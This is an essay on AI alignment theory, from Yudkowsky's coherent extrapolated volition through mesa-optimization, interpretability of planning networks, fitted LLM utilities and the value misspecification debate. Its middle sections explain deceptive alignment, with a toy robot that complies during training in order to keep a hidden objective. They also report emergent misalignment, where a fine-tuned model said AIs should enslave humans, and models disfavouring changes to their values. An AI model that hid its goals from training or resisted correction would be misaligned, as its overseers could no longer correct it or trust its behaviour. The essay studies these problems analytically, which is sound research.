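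Researchers could directly test whether a goal survives a change of concepts by attaching it to a concept in one learned model. They would then replace that model with a more accurate one that uses different variables, and have an automatic method translate the goal. The important cases are those the two models classify differently, such as a material that counts as diamond under the old physics but not the new. If the translated goal kept matching people's considered judgements in these cases as the models improved, an ontological crisis would be an engineering problem. If several translations fitted both models equally well but valued these cases differently, better prediction alone would not be enough to determine how to translate the goal.

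## Whether a predictor can answer what people would want

If a woman stops believing in ghosts, an AI running CEV would predict what she now wants for the dead, so no programmer would have to translate her old wish. Yudkowsky intended such predictions to be matters of fact, which an AI would get right more often as its world model improved. This requires that "what she would want" have a definite answer and that the AI be able to estimate it without doing serious harm, and critics have questioned both conditions.

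### Making the question precise

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), Yudkowsky compared the problem to chess. Telling a computer to make "good moves", or wise and well-informed ones, gives it nothing to calculate. With a rule for recognizing a won position, a computer with unlimited computing power could search every continuation and play perfectly. Real chess programs fall far short of that, but their programmers know what they are approximating. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to define helping people in a similar way.

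Suppose a woman is about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. The AI's model of how she makes decisions, if accurate, predicts that she will drink. The AI then separates her values (U in the expected utility formula) from her beliefs (P), replaces her beliefs with its own, and runs the decision again. Say that water is worth 1 to her and bleach −1,000. If she is 99.99% sure that the glass contains water, drinking has an expected utility of 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.9. If the AI is 99% sure that it contains bleach, the figure is 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 1,000, or about −990, so the AI concludes that she would refuse the glass if she knew what it knows.

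This works only if her decisions can be divided into a U and a P. Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting a consistent utility function out of it would take more than adding knowledge and running the model forward. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits all three choices. An AI could still help, for instance by letting her choose from all three at once, giving her the topping she would enjoy most, or working out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular.

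Those methods may produce three different pizzas. A perfect predictor could predict what she would do in each case without determining which prediction to act on. What she would want becomes a factual question only after someone has chosen the conditions under which the AI should consult her.

### Sobel's objections to the ideal adviser

Philosophers had worked on this choice for over a century. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of all his options. John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later developed similar theories, which Rosati (1995) called "Ideal Advisor" views. Loeb (1995) attributed their appeal to the combination of two intuitions, that what is good for someone should be somehow connected to what moves her, and that her motives are better guides when she knows the facts. In an example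 from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

The theories use an informed person's advice because that person's own desires can be useless to someone uninformed. Someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts should look up the time. Her fully informed self already knows it and so has no desire to look it up, but would advise her to do so.

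In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the whole approach is "unworkable". Muehlhauser and Williamson asked which of his objections also apply to extrapolating one person's wishes, since CEV may need to do that before it can combine the wishes of billions. They thought CEV could meet a lower standard than the philosophers' theories, because a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV only has to be accurate enough for the AI to choose a good successor.

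One objection is that people's outlooks change, so a person has many possible informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested simulating versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a parliament like Bostrom's. A commenter asked why voting and trading should be acceptable within one person when people do not accept them as the final way to settle conflicts with each other. The result also depends on which versions are included. If most of the person's possible lives would drive them mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

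Sobel also argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may spoil their judgement of another. He imagined an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. A parliament avoids the need to forget because each member lives only one life, but then no member has the experience to compare them all.

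Yudkowsky doubted that living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he did not want an AI to treat that prediction as a reason to give him the drug. He wanted his extrapolated self to care about his possible future selves without adopting their cravings. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this moves Sobel's problem into the definition of extrapolation without solving it.

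Finally, an adviser used to a near-perfect life might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky attributed this to people feeling losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Suppose that the adviser's life is worth 100, an ordinary life 30 and no life 0. Judged by outcomes alone, the ordinary life is clearly worth living. But if the adviser feels it as a loss of 70 and doubles that, it scores −140, which looks worse than death if death still counts as 0. Yudkowsky expected a good extrapolation to remove this bias, because evaluations that depend on a person's current position are already inconsistent. Another commenter noted that the adviser could recommend improving the person's life to match its own. Both are good replies to the particular mistake Sobel described.

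A more basic worry, and one harder to answer, comes from Sobel, whom Murphy (1999) quotes as saying that the limitations removed by these theories "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman may treasure a friendship partly because she has time for only a few. If the extrapolation gives her unlimited time, it may accurately predict the wishes of someone to whom that friendship means little. CEV would give such distant wishes less power to bring things about. This limits the damage, but it also means the AI can make less use of what she would have learned.

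It is also unclear why informed wishes should have more authority than uninformed ones. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage saying that defenders of these theories usually think an informed response makes something good, rather than detecting that it was already good. But people normally value better information because it helps them detect things. The post expresses uncertainty about how far this objection applies to CEV. CEV has an answer in simple cases, because Fred would be indignant at getting an empty box and so already prefers the informed choice. The answer is weaker for changes that Fred has never wanted. Yudkowsky did not claim that CEV had moral authority, and wrote in 2004 that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

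### Which changes count as growing wiser

The 2004 paper avoids a circular definition of wisdom by having a better-informed Fred define it first. Successively wiser versions of Fred can then revise the definition until it stops changing. Yudkowsky compared this process to climbing a mountain from its foothills.

A repeated process can have more than one stable endpoint, and where it starts then determines which one it reaches. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 5 leads towards 10 from any starting number. Repeatedly taking the cube root leads towards 1 from any positive number and towards −1 from any negative number. Nobody knows which kind of process human reflection resembles, and Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable endpoints.

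The order of learning could matter as much as the starting point. Fred, for example, might study the history of his people's wars and a philosophy of forgiveness. If he starts with the history, he may become bitter and dismiss the philosophy, but if he starts with the philosophy, he may read the history with pity. An AI could predict both outcomes perfectly. To combine them, it would need a weight for each order of study, and no fact about Fred obviously determines those weights.

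Some people might not want to be extrapolated at all. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that much depends on their surroundings and how they compete for status. Some of this competition may lead people to want their views protected from further reflection. CEV is supposed to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated, so if someone wants their present views frozen, the AI must either stop there or overrule them by a standard they do not accept.

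The AI also needs a model that contains whatever allows a person to become wiser. People sometimes change their goals when they understand more about their lives, whereas a chess program given more time only plays better chess. A table of everything Fred has bought might predict his next purchase quite well, but extrapolating from it wouldn't show what he would want if he were wiser. Nobody has a theory of what a model must include for the extrapolation to work. This is a serious gap, because the makers may not recognize a failure. Yudkowsky expected the wishes of much wiser people to seem strange, so the makers could mistake nonsense from an inadequate model for wisdom.

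A model of Fred would also have to learn from a model of the world. If the programmers built in the false assumption that harsher punishments always reduce crime, every simulated Fred would learn from experience that they do. Asking a more capable AI to work out what the programmers meant by "wiser" would help only if they had something definite in mind.

Arbital rejects the simpler approach of predicting what people will actually think in a thousand years, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer and because people without an AI's help might have damaged their minds by then. In 2004 Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of calculation that would stop an AI from endlessly consulting a future that depended on its own decision. He also worried that people might come to rely on the AI for their moral opinions, and might someday ask and be told, "The only answering procedure you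 know is asking your volition."

### Whether reflection brings people together

Even if each person had one clear extrapolated wish, CEV would need many of those wishes to agree. Yudkowsky expected knowledge and reflection to increase agreement. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, an essay on LessWrong, argues the opposite. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may all treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their beliefs are a better guide to how they vote or give to charity, and better still to how they would remake the universe with complete power. A universe that one of them considered ideal could be terrible to another.

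If so, the AI will find less agreement the further it extrapolates. The essay therefore recommends combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. That order would preserve the agreement people already have on everyday matters. But a combined list of wishes, unlike a mind, has no mistaken beliefs to correct and cannot reconsider its aims, so the AI would need a different account of what extrapolating the list means.

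In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would make a simulated fundamentalist's decision process expect the same events that the AI expects, rather than just tell him that God does not exist and watch him argue. He thought this would mostly remove abstract ideology, except where it affected concrete situations that people live through. Asked whether this had always been the plan, he said he had not explicitly formulated the issue in 2004 and was still unsure how to balance people's stated principles against their urges. The AI will probably find more agreement if it gives more weight to everyday urges than to principles.

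Another commenter expected people with different values to compromise on a joint utility function, as they have increasingly cooperated over time. This could work even if their values never converged. But the terms of a compromise depend on what each side gets if talks fail, so the AI would have to choose a starting position for the bargaining as well as predict its result.

One reader proposed guarding against bad extrapolations by having the AI act only where a group's present and extrapolated wishes overlap. People could then reject a prediction that seemed wrong to them. Fred's plan to kill Steve would still fail, because his extrapolated self opposes it. But the rule would also stop the AI from ending a cruel practice that people still supported and would later regret. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating people's wishes partly so that an AI could end such practices.

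The AI might also find no agreement on anything. In 2004 Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent. Arbital, however, says that if an extrapolation finds no general wish to avoid being destroyed by a paperclip-making AI, the makers should suspect that they defined extrapolation badly. That is sensible for such a basic wish, but it lets them revise the definition whenever they dislike how little agreement they find. Arbital warns of this danger, because if a project tried a dozen definitions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

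### When the model is a person

A more accurate predictor may cause a moral problem. To predict what Fred would say about his grief, an AI might model him in such detail that the model grieves. Yudkowsky discussed this in "Nonperson Predicates", published on 27 December 2008 and summarized in *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*. An AI that tries out many models of people could create conscious beings and destroy them when it rejects the models.

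Yudkowsky wanted a test, called a nonperson predicate, that would let the AI run a model only if the model was definitely not a person. The test may wrongly reject harmless models, but it must never approve a person. Suppose an AI has 1,000 candidate models, ten of which would be people. A test that approves 600 harmless models and rejects the other 400 is safe, even though the AI could have used 390 of the rejected models. A test that makes only one mistake in 1,000 is unsafe if that mistake is to approve a person. The test also has to be done before the AI runs the model, because running it may create a person. A test that rejected every model would be safe but useless, and Yudkowsky had no better one to offer.

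The 2004 paper offers a partial solution, which is to predict populations instead of individuals. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition after a perfect extrapolation. He thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid", such as writing the next version of the procedure. Even very crude models based on little information might correctly predict some of humanity's wishes.

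Statistics supports part of this. If each of 1,000 people independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agree has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. For eight billion people, it is less than a thousandth of a point. The AI could therefore be quite unsure about each person and almost certain about the overall share. But the calculation assumes the AI's errors are independent. If it overestimates everyone's tolerance in the same way, adding more people doesn't correct the mistake. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's four-point range would have to cover such shared errors.

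Avoiding conscious models might itself produce shared errors. Yudkowsky worried that the restriction could bias the predictions or keep the extrapolation from starting. It might also prevent the AI from predicting which simulations people would decide count as conscious, which it would need to know to apply the restriction. He wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." In his later comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he still had no good idea how an extrapolated self could care about conscious experiences without having any. He compared this to modelling things getting wet without modelling water.

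An AI could avoid killing such models by keeping them running. Another commenter quoted Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which some civilizations create living simulations only if they intend never to switch them off. But the simulated people could still be harmed while they run. To find out whether Fred would regret a war, the AI might make a model of him live through one.

### A goal that the AI can only estimate

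CEV is one of a family of proposals that Bostrom called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* (2022) defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to state such a goal precisely. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

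The goal is defined by an idealized computation that the AI can only estimate, but the AI can still use that estimate to choose between plans. A very distant digit of π has a definite value, and a logical inductor can give sensible odds on it without calculating it. In the same way, an AI could estimate how the ideal computation would score a plan. Suppose the AI assigns a 70% chance to a score of 10 and a 30% chance to a score of −40. The plan's expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the AI rejects it even though its score is probably positive. The AI's estimate can change as its reasoning improves, while the definition of its goal stays the same.

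Christiano's approach therefore keeps the definition of the goal separate from the AI's estimates of it, as the 2004 paper did when it made approximating humanity's wishes a question of fact. But if the idealized computation represents people badly or makes them deliberate under conditions that distort their judgement, the definition itself will be wrong, and a better estimate will reproduce the mistake more faithfully. The commenter on the metaethical AI talk liked Christiano's design because it commits its makers to fewer assumptions about the nature of morality. They would still have to choose whose deliberation the computation represents and the conditions it takes place under. Defining the goal mathematically also doesn't guarantee that the AI can estimate it well without creating conscious models.

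### How to test a predictor of wishes

Researchers can use language models, which are trained to predict text, to check Yudkowsky's guess about crude models. They can give a model someone's interviews or earlier survey answers and compare its predictions with her answers to new questions. They should also ask her the new questions twice, because people are not fully consistent. For example, if she repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later and the model predicts 60% of her original answers, the model matches those answers 75% as often as she does.

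Such a study tests whether a model can predict people's present opinions, not their extrapolated ones. A model could score well by predicting the usual answers for a person's age, religion and politics, yet be unable to predict how learning more would change her answers. Learning to reproduce common mistakes might even make it worse at predicting extrapolated wishes.

A closer test would record the model's predictions before people studied a question and discussed it for several weeks. Researchers could then see whether the model predicted the changes as well as the original opinions. They could also give randomly chosen groups the same material in different orders and see whether the groups ended up with different views. Finally, they could measure whether the views of people with opposing ideologies moved closer together, and whether this happened on questions about the distant future as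 well as on everyday ones.

If the groups converged and the model predicted their final views, this would be evidence that it can make short extrapolations like Fred's choice of box. It would be much weaker evidence that the model can predict what a person would want after fifty more years of growing up, or after becoming far more intelligent, because researchers have no real people to compare those predictions with. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the researchers had chosen well when they set the reading material, the length of the discussion and what counted as being better informed.

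## Whether trained models hold knowledge and aims apart

A language model could predict people's wishes perfectly and still do nothing to fulfil them. Yudkowsky relied on a goal system to act on such predictions, and its programmers would have known what it contained because they wrote it. Nobody writes a goal system for a trained network. Gradient descent adjusts the same parameters whether an error came from a false belief or a bad choice, so researchers have to examine the trained network to see whether it has anything like separate parts for knowledge and aims. If it does, its makers might be able to correct a bad aim without damaging what the network knows. If knowledge and aims are entangled, as Goertzel expected, correcting one may change the other.

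### Objectives that nobody wrote

The idea of an AI with one explicit goal survived in a theory about how training might produce such an AI by accident. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper that MIRI supported, defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, so the optimizer was the person who designed it. Gradient descent has made most image classifiers accurate, but they aren't optimizers either, because they do no searching themselves.

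If planning earns more reward than fixed habits when a network is trained to solve puzzles, gradient descent may produce a network that plans. That network will rank its plans by an objective that no programmer chose. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it works one level beneath the training procedure.

Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. It might learn to go to doors or to red things. Both objectives earn the full reward in training, but they lead to different places once the doors are blue and other objects are red. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about smiles and smiley faces, but in his example the makers had also chosen a poor target. Here the reward is exactly what they wanted, and the network can still learn the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues named this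 mismatch between the reward and the learned objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is a mismatch between the reward and what the makers want. The institute's programmers would have written the goal themselves, so its early texts dealt much more with the outer problem.

A mesa-optimizer might also know what its makers want without adopting it as its objective. Training can change the objective to match the reward, but it can also add information about the reward to the network's world model and leave the objective as it was. In a toy example, a robot crosses a small grid five times. Its makers want it to reach corner A, while its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. Training covers only the first two runs. If the robot goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to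 A twice, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the last three runs. A robot whose world model includes all this will therefore do what its makers want throughout training.

Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. They thought it required an objective that extends beyond a single round of training, some knowledge of what the training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. They treated whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions.

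They also considered building the old division in by hand. Engineers could write the search procedure and train a separate component to predict the reward. The engineers would then know where the objective was, as in the institute's designs, but not whether it was right, because the trained component could misjudge situations unlike its training examples.

### One objective or many habits

All of this assumes that a planning network has a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable, but admitted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an alternative called shard theory, which started as an account of human values. Turner was working at the time at CHAI, the Berkeley centre behind assistance games. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the idea with someone who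 sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts gain influence in similar situations. On this view, a person's values are a collection of these influences, or shards, each active only in some contexts.

Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the proposal with research in psychology and neuroscience. Her review repeats Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it, and to model where it might be. The baby acquires that part of its world model because juice was rewarding, so the knowledge and the desire develop together. Bose found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less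 local than it suggests.

Pope discussed what this means for AI on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), which presented the choice as one between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The two pictures imply different experimental results. If a network has one objective, that objective should explain its choices everywhere, including in situations not covered in training, whereas if it has shards, its apparent goal should change with its surroundings in ways that researchers can predict.

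### Cheese in a maze

A maze-solving network gives some support to the second picture. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. (Turner was one of the researchers.)

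They tried to predict its choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the decision point to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision point to the cheese in steps. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. A planner that aimed only to reach the cheese would ignore it, since the network cannot walk through walls. Nearby cheese seems to attract the network more strongly, much as it would if a shard were guiding the choice.

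Mini and colleagues then examined a layer halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers followed the cheese. In 200 cases, the researchers copied the activity of those 11 channels from one maze into another. The network's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze.

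Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network. On an index of how readily it went to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695, but moving the real cheese worked better than either. Other parts of the network must therefore also respond to cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals and represents them redundantly in many places.

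The researchers describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but the channels could just as well be the network's record of where the cheese is. Fred's assistant hands over the wrong box whether someone changes its goal or convinces it that the diamond has moved. Similarly, the edits to the maze network may have given it a false belief about where the cheese is and left its tendency to go to the cheese unchanged. The experiment cannot distinguish a changed goal from a false belief, because this network uses the cheese's location only to determine where to go. The researchers therefore found channels they could edit without finding a goal system separate from a world model.

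### Plans in a box-pushing game

Two studies of the puzzle game Sokoban went further and found a network predicting the results of its own moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and good players have to plan. The network, of a type called DRC, learns from reward alone, and its engineers gave it no explicit model of how the game works.

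Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes could predict whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for the first five steps of a level, the routes improved during those steps.

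To test whether the network's internal plans affected its moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then edited its activity so that the plan followed the long route. Edits at the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The plans therefore help to cause the network's moves.

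Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. They found 59 channels that store planned movements, with most channels storing movements in a single direction. Erasing what these channels stored at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Other weights extend each planned path one square at a time in the direction of the push, and so encode where a push will take a box. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along the path and removes it. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

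The weights that extend the paths serve as part of a world model, although nobody designed the network to have one. Taufeeque and colleagues also found something like a goal system, in which targets add positive activity to a path, obstacles add negative activity, and the network follows the path with more activity. They concluded that the network is a real example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment.

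The network is still not divided the way the institute proposed. The same numbers represent a planned path and measure how good it is, but they don't include the network's preference for short routes. The network learned this preference because it lost 0.1 of reward for each step in training, yet it doesn't give a long path a lower score. It usually takes the short path because that path finishes growing from target to box sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Removing the preference would require changing the planning mechanism, since the network's values have no entry for length.

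Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that the boxes in his diagram need not match any data structure, so a DRC network is compatible with the diagram. It is less compatible with a plan to inspect the goal separately. A network that has the same aim in every level also doesn't show what happens in one that does thousands of different jobs. Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

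### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers know much less about the mechanisms inside large language models, but they can ask the models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models answer "A" or "B" to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated each question with the order reversed, then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers.

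They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences like those for pizza toppings that Arbital describes. Larger models also came closer to the expected utility formula, in that their utility for a gamble was near the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average for the individual candidates,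 as it should be if a model combines a forecast with a separate ranking of outcomes.

Another test used situations that could lead to a good or a bad result, with different probabilities. Larger models valued each situation according to its likely result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models' preferences depended on what they knew about causes. These results come closer than any other evidence from language models to showing P and U as distinct quantities.

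Some of the fitted values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues noted that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

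A utility function can describe a set of answers without being what produced them. A model that imitated a writer with consistent opinions would also give consistent answers, and the utilities fitted to those answers would be the writer's. Mazeika and colleagues responded to this problem partly by training probes that could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. But a probe can detect information that a network does not use. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes had relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan, which made the probes less effective for editing the network.

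Another difficulty is that answers to forced choices between two options are highly sensitive to wording, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. The paper cites an experiment in which models favoured different values when they did not have to choose between two options. Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for the order of the options, but other parts of the question can also vary.

The most important question is whether the preferences guide action. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four subjects, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Yet consistent answers about outcomes did not reliably turn into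 motives, which the paper's subtitle calls "a utility-behavior gap". *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead inferred preferences from models' choices of action under uncertainty, and these described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

A fitted utility function is therefore good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently, but much weaker evidence that it has a goal system, which has to select actions as well as answer questions about them. This also complicates the idea that developers could retrain a model's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues moved one model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions, but it might not carry over to the model's actions.

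### When one lesson changes the whole character

Other experiments changed a model's conduct and then looked at how far the change spread. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. When they asked it a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

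The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. In a comparison set, the user asked for insecure code for a lesson on computer security, and the assistant supplied it. Training on those examples did not make the model hostile. A programmer who secretly sabotages users is probably malicious in other ways, and the model had presumably learned this connection from human writing. Its existing knowledge appears to have determined how training on a narrow task changed its general behavior.

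That result fits Goertzel and Pitt's picture of goals embedded in a network of concepts better than it fits a utility function stored in one file. Editing one line of such a file should leave the other lines unchanged, but here the trainers changed one kind of behaviour and the model's character changed too. The same connections might help well-intentioned developers if teaching a model honesty in one subject also made it more honest in others.

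A model's character may still be partly separable from its knowledge. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's average internal activity when it showed a trait, such as malice or flattery, with its average when it did not. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding activity in this direction strengthened the trait, and training that produced the trait moved the model's activity in the same direction. Subtracting this activity after training weakened the trait but also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability. Adding it during training instead, so that the parameters did not have to change to produce it, worked better.

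Researchers can alter a broad trait and keep most of a model's knowledge, though the change sometimes has drawbacks. Unlike a utility function, a direction for malice does not specify which futures the model would bring about if it had the power. The institute wanted to inspect and preserve that specification.

### Does a model that understands values change the problem?

By 2023 language models could discuss moral questions sensibly, and some people concluded that the institute's warnings had been wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published that October, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave the most careful version of this claim. He did not say that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. He distinguished three things:

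- An AI may understand human values, in the sense that the knowledge is somewhere inside it.
- People may have a function they can consult, which tells them how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- An AI may be motivated to bring about outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett thought that MIRI had expected both the second and the third to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to providing the second. People can ask the model whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. They could not get this from a superintelligence that hid its understanding or lied about it.

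In Barnett's paraphrase, MIRI replied that the argument had always been about getting an AI to care. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made this point in 2013, answering Loosemore and others with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Soares has likewise said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at any target at all, rather than choosing the target.

The early texts support MIRI on the first of Barnett's three points and on the importance of the third. In 2004 Yudkowsky treated what humanity wishes as a factual question that a capable AI could answer, and he did not rank choosing the target as the hardest problem. MIRI later wrote in its technical agenda that building systems intelligent enough to work out the intended goals is "not sufficient".

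MIRI's writers treated specifying the target as a serious difficulty of its own. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The wish comes true in a way that harms her, because it left out her health and everything else the person valued. Yudkowsky has since said that the essay is about how much information human values contain, not about what an AI would understand. That fairly describes its central claim, although many readers reasonably took it as a parable about AI too. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he compared a dangerous AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse has told it only to fill a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective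 left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett is therefore right that MIRI described two hard problems, and that one of them now looks easier. It looks easier mostly because AI came to understand language before it became too powerful to correct. Bensinger had argued in 2013 that programmers could not simply tell a young AI to become Friendly once it was intelligent enough. They would have to write the instruction in code, because the AI would not understand what they meant until it was too powerful to correct. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". GPT-4 could understand English sentences in 2023, but it could not control the Earth. Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language ability so early, and that it changed some of their expectations.

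How much this helps depends on what people do with the function. Suppose a model judges plans as well as a careful person, approving every good plan and only one in every 1,000 bad ones. It would be useful for judging the plans people usually consider. But if a powerful search generates a million plans, of which ten are good, the model approves those ten and about 1,000 bad ones, so a plan chosen at random from the approved set has about a 1% chance of being good. A search for the highest-rated plan may do even worse, because it can find the plans that the model overrates most. Yudkowsky's tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" were an early example of the same problem.

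Barnett called it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, since the standard in the 2007 essay was only the judgements that a person would make. This is a good answer to the objection that the function is imperfect. It does not address what happens when a strong optimizer searches for the function's errors, a worry also raised in early LessWrong discussions, so the function is safest in a system that does not search very hard.

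A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. People around 2015 had imagined an AI that would carry out a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is stronger evidence than an ability to answer moral questions, because it concerns what the models do. It also supports Loosemore's view that an AI that knew its makers' intentions would act on them, at least in ordinary cases. But the companies trained these models to satisfy people's intentions. As Hubinger and colleagues' robot example illustrates, a model would behave well in training whether it had adopted its makers' aims or had only learned what they were. Present models may well have adopted those aims, or be a mixture of habits that fits neither description, but their ordinary behaviour cannot settle which is true.

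### Aims written for the model to read

AI companies now make direct use of their models' understanding of language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models, written mainly for the models to read. It describes in ordinary English the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and it usually gives reasons instead of bare rules. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2001 that an AI would look for the principles behind its programmers' statements. Anthropic states many of its own principles in the constitution and uses the document in training.

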